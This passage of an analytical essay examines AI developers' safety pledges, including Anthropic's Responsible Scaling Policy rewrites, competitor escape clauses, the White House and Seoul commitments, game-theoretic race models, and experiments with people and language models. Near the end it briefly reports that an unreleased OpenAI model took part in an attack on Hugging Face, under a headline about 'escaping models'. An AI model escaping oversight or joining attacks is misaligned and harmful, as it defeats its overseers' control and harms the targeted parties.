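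A larger change concerned competitors. By May 2025, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the American government to regulate. Less than two years earlier, Anthropic had rejected much the same argument in a footnote.

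This version kept the duty to pause, but Anthropic could avoid a pause by finding quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance. In the same month, Anthropic put its first ASL-3 protections into use and amended the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the threats at that level did not call for such protection. Even if it was right, the company could still change what its pledge required shortly before having to comply.

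### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The demanding safeguards for the most dangerous models are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

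An appendix contains what remains of the pledge. Two of its promises apply to a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if copying it costs no more than it cost the rival, though it won't necessarily delay to do so.

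The company must now also publish a list of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, it must explain how it compares with those developers and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must approve the decision if this argument plays a major role. After readers raised questions, Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause in other circumstances. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision open.

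Both the 2025 text and version 3.0 make restraint depend on rivals, but only the 2025 text required Anthropic to hold back when it was unsure about them. In 2025 it had to hold back unless it concluded that a rival was going ahead without safeguards. Since February 2026 it has been free to go ahead unless it has clear evidence that it is well in front or strong evidence that its rivals are safe. Developers know little about one another's unreleased models, and Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

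### The reasons for the change

In an explanation published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected dangerous capability levels to be easy to recognise, but they were not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation.

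The third difficulty was that the highest requirements might be impossible for any company to meet alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In the policy, Anthropic called the underlying trouble a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

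Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his own, blunter account in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds that most people thought required protection from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also described "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to conclude that its models had not crossed the thresholds, because admitting that they had could have been extremely damaging. He does not think this pressure led staff to make unreasonable calls.

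Karnofsky says Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. This is a fair description of the 2025 text but a less accurate one of the 2023 text, which made an exception only for an actor close to a rogue state.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers had also made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its requirements if it confirmed that another developer had released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind left itself more discretion. It wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that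 its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", but did not specify how many organisations would have to do so or how similar their protocols would have to be.

OpenAI's condition sets a minimum, but that minimum falls if the least careful rival becomes even less careful. Clauses like these can also trigger one another. If one company lowers its safeguards, a second has a reason to lower its own, and the second company's decision can then allow a third to do the same, with each acting within its published policy.

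### When a pledge is worth keeping

In the payoff table, developer A gains 1 by racing, whatever B does. If breaking a promise to hold back would make A lose staff, customers and trust worth *c*, A keeps the promise only when *c* is at least 1. An escape clause removes this loss when B races. The table below shows what A does and what it gets under different promises.

| A's promise | If B restrains | If B races |
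|---|---|---|
| None | A races and gets 4 | A races and gets 1 |
| Unconditional, *c* = 0.5 | A races and gets 3.5 | A races and gets 0.5 |
| Unconditional, *c* = 2 | A restrains and gets 3 | A restrains and gets 0 |
| With an escape clause, *c* = 2 | A restrains and gets 3 | A races and gets 1 |

A keeps an unconditional promise if breaking it would do A enough harm. But nothing binds B, which does best by racing, so A gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without the promise. A company that considered only these payoffs would never make such a promise.

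The table leaves out some benefits that Anthropic hoped for. The company expected the pledge to push its own staff to build safeguards and to lead other companies to adopt similar policies, and it hoped governments would be ready to help by the time the hardest requirements arrived. Anthropic's researchers did develop better filters against misuse to meet ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the American government, whose help the highest safety levels depended on, did not act as Anthropic had hoped.

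The escape clause protects A from the worst outcome, but A itself decides when it applies. If outsiders believe A's false claims that B is racing, the penalty for breaking the pledge is weaker, just as it is when breaches go unnoticed. A company can also avoid a pause it expects to be damaging by amending its policy first, so the pledge holds only if breaking it and amending it would both hurt the company more than pausing. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost, and amended its policy when it foresaw a pause that might last years. Giving up the pledge therefore seems to have been worse for Anthropic than meeting the ASL-3 requirements but better than a very long pause.

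Raising the penalty *c* can weaken the risk assessment without producing any more restraint, as the pressure that Karnofsky describes shows. A company that would suffer badly from either a pause or an open breach has a strong reason to find that its model falls just short of the threshold. If the tests are ambiguous, it may be able to do so without anyone lying.

Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry because some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. That is consistent with the table, where B scores highest by racing while A holds back. His objection is stronger if those companies would also rather race than join a pause that covered everyone. If B scored joint restraint below the 1 it gets when both race, it would lose from a deal in which both hold back, and A could not change that by setting a good example. Anthropic's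 official explanation is more hopeful because it describes a collective action problem, in which all the parties would gain by acting together.

### Giving up a lead

The payoff table also leaves out the future. A developer that pauses for a year loses that year's revenue and may also return in a weaker position, with less influence over what happens next. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed this kind of loss in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). War destroys some of what two states are fighting over, so some peaceful division would leave both better off. They may still fight if one is growing stronger, because it cannot commit to not demanding more later, and the declining state may prefer to fight while it is still ahead.

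Let a leading developer and a follower consider a pause that is worth *V* to them in total. By racing now, the leader could secure *L* and the follower *F*. If the leader pauses, the follower catches up and could later secure *F*′ by racing, valued in today's terms. From then on the follower will not settle for less than *F*′, so the most the leader can get from the pause is *V* − *F*′. It refuses if *L* is larger than that, which is the same as

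*F*′ − *F* > *V* − (*L* + *F*).

The left side is the shift in power towards the follower, and the right side is what the two save by not racing. The deal fails if the shift is larger than the saving.

Suppose a pause is worth 10 to the two developers together, while a race now would give the leader 6 and the follower 2, so the pause saves 2. If the pause lets the follower's position improve from 2 to 5, that shift of 3 is larger than the saving, and the leader can expect at most 5 from pausing, less than the 6 it would get by racing now. The follower would promise to take only 3 and leave the leader with 7, which is better for both than racing now. But once it has caught up, it can get 5 by racing and has no reason to keep the promise. If its position improved only to 3, the shift would be 1, less than the saving, and a deal would be possible.

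A pause is also easier to agree on when racing is more dangerous. If avoiding the race made the pause worth 12 instead of 10, the saving would be 4, and the leader could get as much as 7 even with the larger shift. The follower could also help by paying the leader in advance, though a company that paid another to slow down would probably have to answer to antitrust authorities. The most direct remedy is for the follower to pause too, so that the gap between them stays roughly the same.

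Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead fits this account closely. The company is willing to use up its lead on safety work, but the promise ends at about the point where more restraint would let a rival overtake it. Its warning that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research is also about future influence. The account fits less well in two other respects. In Powell's simplest cases a war settles the division for good, while a developer that races ahead may lose its lead again within months, so *L* may be smaller than an overconfident leader thinks. Powell's model explains why a leader would not want to be bound to pause alone, but no rival had offered Anthropic a deal in February 2026, so there was no negotiation for the model to explain.

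### Correction or broken promise

Karnofsky presents the withdrawal as openly correcting a mistake. He doubts that a policy like this would make any frontier company pause alone for long, and thinks it is better to admit this early than to abandon the rules at the last moment. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay later in 2026 show that developers sometimes hold back alone, but for far less than the years he feared. He accepts that regulators may now dismiss the companies' safety recommendations as empty talk. They may also conclude that they cannot leave the matter to companies, which he thinks is true.

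Others see a broken promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people had relied on Anthropic's promises in making important decisions. Karnofsky regrets that people took the pledge as a firm commitment to pause unilaterally, and holds Anthropic responsible for giving that impression. The impression was natural, since Anthropic had written that it would "commit to pause". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the original policy in the same way.

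How far the withdrawal should reduce trust in Anthropic depends on how likely a company that keeps its promises would have been to withdraw the same pledge. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic is such a company, and thinks a company that doesn't keep its promises would withdraw a pledge like this nine times in ten. If a company that does keep them would withdraw it only three times in ten, the observer's confidence in Anthropic should fall to 25 per cent. If the pledge was so badly designed that even a reliable company would withdraw it eight times in ten, confidence should fall only to about 47 per cent.

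Internal records could help settle which account is closer to the truth. Karnofsky reports that he had pushed for the change for about a year. His account would be supported if the documents from early 2025 are mostly about flaws in the design, while the critics' would be supported if the push began when a costly pause started to look likely. Responses to Anthropic's later promises are also a test. Rivals and governments that had lost trust would ask for outside checks or legal penalties where they had once accepted the company's word, though they might ask the same of any company.

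The best evidence would be a case in which keeping one of the remaining promises required a large sacrifice. If Anthropic clearly led with a highly capable model, could not show that the model was safe and delayed it, the rewrite would look as if it had replaced a promise Anthropic could not keep with one it could. If Anthropic redefined "highly capable" instead, the critics would have the better case.

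Anthropic has already changed that definition. In July 2026 it decided that a model would not meet its test for accelerating AI research if overall progress stayed level or slowed, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI's help. The company explained that it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this has proved hard to define. The promise can still apply, because a model also qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost. But Anthropic's own decision removed one situation in which it might have had to delay.

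## The White House and Seoul promises: whether reputation is enough

Anthropic made its pause pledge alone and could amend it alone. In July 2023 and May 2024, it also joined many of its competitors in making public promises to governments. Those promises should have been harder to drop, but the governments set no penalty for breaking them. A company that broke one risked only its *reputation for keeping promises*, meaning others' belief that it will do what it has said even when doing so hurts it.

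### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour), to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to guard unreleased models' weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run them. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

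The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor the companies in the meantime. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so a company behind the leaders could release its best model without having to meet the commitments. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

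Few of these promises involve much restraint. Red-teaming may delay a release a little, but none of the eight commitments requires a company to stop developing a model if the tests go badly.

The promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could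 not keep its risks below the thresholds.

That last promise calls for the hardest kind of restraint, and all 16 companies made it. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. It may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, though it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. Companies may also change their approach to the commitments if they publicly explain why. This permission covers the promise not to develop a dangerous model, so a company could argue that it may drop that promise if it gives its reasons.

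### How the companies scored on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

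The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45.

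Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped them sell. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they'd have wanted to advertise anyway. They averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no such models and received the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

Scores were much lower on promises that would give outsiders access or cost money without attracting customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, and only they had red-teamed for every risk on the White House's list. Eight companies scored nothing on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored nothing, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The paper gives the average for weight security as 17 per cent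 in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure is consistent with the individual company scores it reports.

These scores measure disclosure, which may differ from conduct. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company that guards its model weights well has some reason not to describe how. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so OpenAI's 83 per cent may describe what it would have done without promising anything.

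### Who published a framework after Seoul

The first Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or not. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, keeps a list. Early in 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 11 published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Ten of these came from the original 16 signatories. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

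Four more companies had signed by then. A later list from METR includes a framework from one of them, Nvidia, but still none from the same four original signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) compares the contents of the 12 published frameworks. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. The four without conditions for halting development, from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, leave out the most burdensome promise these companies made at Seoul, which was not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain.

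The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reached a harsher conclusion. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports the group's finding that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, "failed to live up to every component" of the promise. This finding and METR's count can both be right, since a company could have published a framework that left out something it was supposed to contain.

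Some disputes are about timing. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025, and published the first model card, a summary of the model's abilities, limits and test results, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them. A report is not much of a safeguard if millions of people are already using the model when it comes out. But it is hard to prove that a late report breaks the promise, because the Seoul text commits companies to report capabilities and limitations publicly without saying when.

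At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given this access by late April 2024, a month before they were due to make further commitments in Seoul.

The Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model became weaker in practice in 2026. METR's December count used the version of Anthropic's policy that still required the company to pause, but Anthropic withdrew that requirement two months later. It published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. However, Anthropic's new policy, like OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, makes an exception for what competitors do, which the Seoul text does not. If these companies continued development because a rival was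 less careful, they would be following their own frameworks but might be breaking the Seoul promise that led to those frameworks.

### What a reputation can enforce

"The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance" (1981), by the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, explains how a promise can hold without a court to enforce it. Customers who cannot check quality before they buy will pay extra to a seller they trust. A seller that cheats saves money once but loses that extra on every later sale, so sellers stay honest as long as the later sales are worth more to them than the saving.

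For reputation to hold AI developers to their promises, somebody must notice when a company breaks its word and must have something to withhold. Staff can leave, recruits can refuse offers, customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell, governments can replace voluntary promises with law, and rivals can drop their own restraint. In Klein and Leffler's account, the people who are cheated are the ones who stop buying, but the people most exposed to a dangerous AI model may not belong to any of these groups. A business that buys coding help from an AI company has little reason of its own to switch if the company skips a test for biological weapons, because the code it gets is no worse.

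Vague wording weakens the threat even when people do care. Let *h* be the chance that others conclude a company has broken its promise when it has, and let *f* be the chance that they conclude so when it has not. If that conclusion costs the company trust worth *R*, breaking the promise costs it *hR* on average, but keeping the promise costs *fR*. In the payoff table, a company gains 1 by racing. It therefore keeps its promise only if

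(*h* − *f*) × *R* > 1.

Suppose a company promises to publish test results on the day of release. Outsiders can easily tell whether it did, so *h* might be 0.8 and *f* 0.1. If trust is worth 2, the left side is 1.4 and the promise holds. If the company instead promises to "empower" safety teams, outsiders would have to guess whether it did. They might accuse it 50 per cent of the time if it broke the promise and 40 per cent of the time if it kept it. The left side falls to 0.2, so the company has little to gain from keeping its promise. Trust would have to be worth more than 10 for the promise to hold.

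When two researchers scored the White House promises for the study by Wang and colleagues, they disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, nearly a quarter, before discussing their scores. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the promises' ambiguous wording and to uneven documentation. The scorers had a rubric and had read hundreds of documents, so a customer or a job applicant would probably do worse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, which would both raise *h* and lower *f*.

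The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten. Reputation could explain the gap, because journalists and officials watch these companies most closely, but large companies may also simply have more staff to write documents. The low scores on model weight security count against the reputation explanation, since even the most closely watched companies did poorly where outsiders could see least.

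### A model in which companies choose whether to promise

Withholding trust can also harm whoever does it. A company that publicly accuses a rival invites scrutiny of its own conduct, and each company would rather let another make the accusation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes this harm in a model of an AI race where companies may promise to be safe or refuse to.

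Two companies race towards a prize worth 10,000, which they reach after 100 steps of development. In each round, a company that develops safely pays 1 and advances one step, while a company that develops unsafely pays nothing and advances 1.5 steps. The companies also split revenue of 4 each round in proportion to their speed. If they finish together, they share the prize. An unsafe company that wins or ties loses everything with probability *r*, the risk of a disaster. A company's average payoff per round is as follows.

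| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | 152.4 × (1 − *r*) | 77 × (1 − *r*) |

When *r* is 0.6, the bottom row becomes 61 and 30.8, and the companies face the same prisoner's dilemma as in racing and restraint. When *r* is 0.1, two unsafe companies get about 69 each, which is more than two safe ones get. When *r* is 0.9, an unsafe company gets only about 15 against a safe rival and has no reason to race. With these speeds, if the risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent, companies race even though both would gain from safety.

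Han and colleagues then let each company offer a safety promise before the race starts. The promise binds only if both companies make it, and arranging it lowers each company's payoff by a small amount per round. Each company follows one of five strategies.

| Strategy | Does it promise? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed, does not punish** | Yes | Safe if the rival also promises, otherwise unsafe |
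| **Committed, punishes** | Yes | The same, but also punishes a rival that breaks its promise |
| **Cheat** | Yes | Always unsafe |
| **Open racer** | No | Always unsafe |
| **Safe without a promise** | No | Always safe |

The model has 100 companies that meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. If another strategy earns *x* more per round than a company's own, the company adopts it with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), which is 50 per cent when the two strategies earn the same and 73 per cent when *x* is 1. Occasionally a company tries a strategy at random. The researchers calculate how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

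The companies that promise and punish do well in the middle range of risk because they never hold back alone. When one of them meets an open racer, no agreement forms, so it races too and does no worse than its rival. When two of them meet, both develop safely and get 51 minus the cost of the agreement. If companies pay that cost only when an agreement forms, safe conduct can spread as long as

51 − cost > 77 × (1 − *r*).

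At a risk of 0.6, the agreement would be worth making even if it cost each company 20 per round.

Honest companies also have to be able to punish cheats without falling behind them. A punishment cuts the cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest company by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, it stays ahead. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops and the cheat wins. Han and colleagues find that cheats survive when punishing slows the punisher this much. Companies that promise but leave the punishing to others make matters worse, because cheats can easily exploit them once punishers have become rare.

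An outside institution can punish instead. It loses no speed by doing so because it isn't in the race. The researchers find much the same pattern of safe conduct with this arrangement. When they halve the punishment, safety improves less in the middle range, where it is needed.

At low risk, most companies in the model end up as open racers, and the researchers see this as an advantage of voluntary promises over rules that punish every unsafe company. That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that a disaster harms only the unsafe company and that social welfare consists only of the companies' own payoffs. If an accident could also hurt the public, racing would be the better outcome only at a much lower risk, or never, and letting companies refuse to promise would look less attractive.

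The White House and Seoul promises lack most of what makes promises work in this model. The signatories did not make them conditional on one another, no one could slow down a company that broke its word, and breaches were often hard to see, whereas in the model everyone sees them at once. Han and colleagues mention reputation only briefly, as one possible way to punish cheats. For this punishment to work, the loss of reputation would have to slow the cheat by more than the accusation slows the accuser. There is little sign of that among the Seoul signatories. Mistral and Zhipu went on releasing models without a framework, and no other signatory is known to have withheld anything from them as a result.

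### What people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested a similar race with real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025. 340 finished, and the main analysis uses 338. Each played a company racing against one other person. Safe development moved a player one step and unsafe development 1.5 steps, and the payments per round matched the 2021 model. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

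Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in both groups. The difference between the groups was negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not.

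The prize may be one reason that even a maximum risk of 90 per cent deterred so few players. The design makes a small lead very valuable, and a single lapse carries a fairly low risk. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival is always safe. A player who is also always safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who is unsafe once wins by half a step, with a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points.

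The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members were unsafe 64 per cent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the others. But the groups played months apart and differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Once the researchers allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk no longer had a statistically significant effect.

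The result in the paper's title comes from analyses of what happened just before each decision, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. When both players had been safe in the previous round, the odds of a player developing unsafely were about a third higher for each step they trailed by. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). It also depends on the player's own last move. Among players who had just been unsafe while their rival was safe, the estimate is slightly reversed, with those in front more likely to be unsafe again. "Drives" is therefore too strong a word for what the experiment found about falling behind.

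The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player would do. Among players whose own last move had been safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe (*p* = 0.002). This effect is also weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline tendency to play unsafe. In that analysis, the odds are 1.3 times as high and the result narrowly misses significance. Even so, it fits the worry in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies that one careless company makes others careless.

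### What language models did in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave this game to seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Han worked on this paper and the other two, so the three are not independent. Each model played both sides in 30 two-player races, and the paper compares the resulting 60 records per model with those of 340 people over the first five rounds.

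The models differed from one another far more than the human groups did. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 17 per cent of its choices, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56 per cent, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. These averages hide differences in how the models and people played. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, while most people mixed safe and unsafe choices at every level of risk. The researchers sorted the records into 11 common patterns of play. People showed all 11, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

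Neither people nor models behaved as evolutionary theory would suggest. Fernández Domingos and Han had modelled their experiment with players who copy successful strategies. With its main settings, their model predicts unsafe choices 99 per cent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. People made unsafe choices 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. This gap is a reason to treat the sharp boundaries in the 2021 model as a guide to the direction of an effect and not its size.

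Falling behind had no consistent effect on the language models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When its instructions described an executive who liked risk, the pattern reversed, and it was unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. The researchers suspect selection, because a player that is often unsafe moves faster and so ends up in front. The same problem affects the human data, where winners had been unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

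Instructions affected play more than position did. Moving from the most cautious description of the executive to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured taste for risk had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). The language models mostly did what the description implied, so we can infer little from their choices about any preference of their own.

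It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers put 685 test questions to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that was not among the seven. It answered 97 per cent of the questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about the expected payoff. The seven models may be better at this, but making a valid move does not prove that a model had kept track of the race.

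Real companies differ from these players in nearly every way that matters for reputation. The human players were strangers who met once and played for a bonus of at most £5. They knew the exact risk, saw each other's move after every round, and could harm only themselves. They had no staff, customers or regulators to disappoint. Above all, nobody in either experiment could make a promise, so neither shows whether companies would keep one. A fairer test would let some pairs promise to be safe before the race and then show each player's record to the next partner. Fernández Domingos and Han name commitment and monitoring among the additions they most want to see.

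## Hidden progress: private information and what rivals can verify

The volunteers in the simulated race saw their opponent's move after every round and knew who was ahead. AI developers see mainly what their rivals release, and a company's strongest model is often one nobody outside has used. A developer weighing a delay has to guess how well its rivals would do without a deal, and such guesses can prevent an agreement that would benefit everyone. The companies can't solve this just by telling each other how strong they are, because each may gain from lying. Inspection would help, but it may reveal what a company most wants to keep secret.

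### Models that outsiders have not seen

Companies usually test a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, report that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an unreleased model more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

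The fullest account of such a gap is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models that Anthropic had trained but not released. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and Anthropic finished training the last one in September or October.

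Anthropic rates its models on an index that combines many test scores. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Model 4 a score of 178.6, against 174.5 for the public model Opus 5.5. Anthropic's scores have lately risen by about 29 points a year, so the 4.1-point gap is roughly seven weeks of progress. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because three of the 15 tests contained broken or excessively hard questions, and leaving those tests out raises Model 4's score by 1.1 points.

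The unreleased models also change the apparent trend. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. Including the internal models raises the estimated pace since October 2025 from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. According to 新智元, METR compared the single-jump explanation with a lasting acceleration by fitting each to the scores of models up to Mythos 5, then predicting the scores of four later models, three of them unreleased. The predictions that assumed a lasting acceleration were off by 1.9 points, and those that assumed a single jump were off by 3.9. A rival would badly want to know which explanation is right, because a lasting acceleration widens Anthropic's lead, while a single jump leaves it about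 where it is.

METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR found such estimates hard to interpret, and the pace of progress had only doubled. A rival who relied on gossip from Anthropic's researchers could overestimate the company's speed several times over.

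Rivals have even less information. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed parts include forecasts of scores for the next few months and an analysis of what might slow progress. Anthropic had also refused a few of METR's requests for data. Rivals now know that Anthropic has sped up, but not exactly how or what it expects next.

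The company's own public statements had been even less informative. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the threshold was. An accurate report can also be out of date. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes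 that Anthropic's February risk report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so its conclusions did not extend to Mythos Preview.

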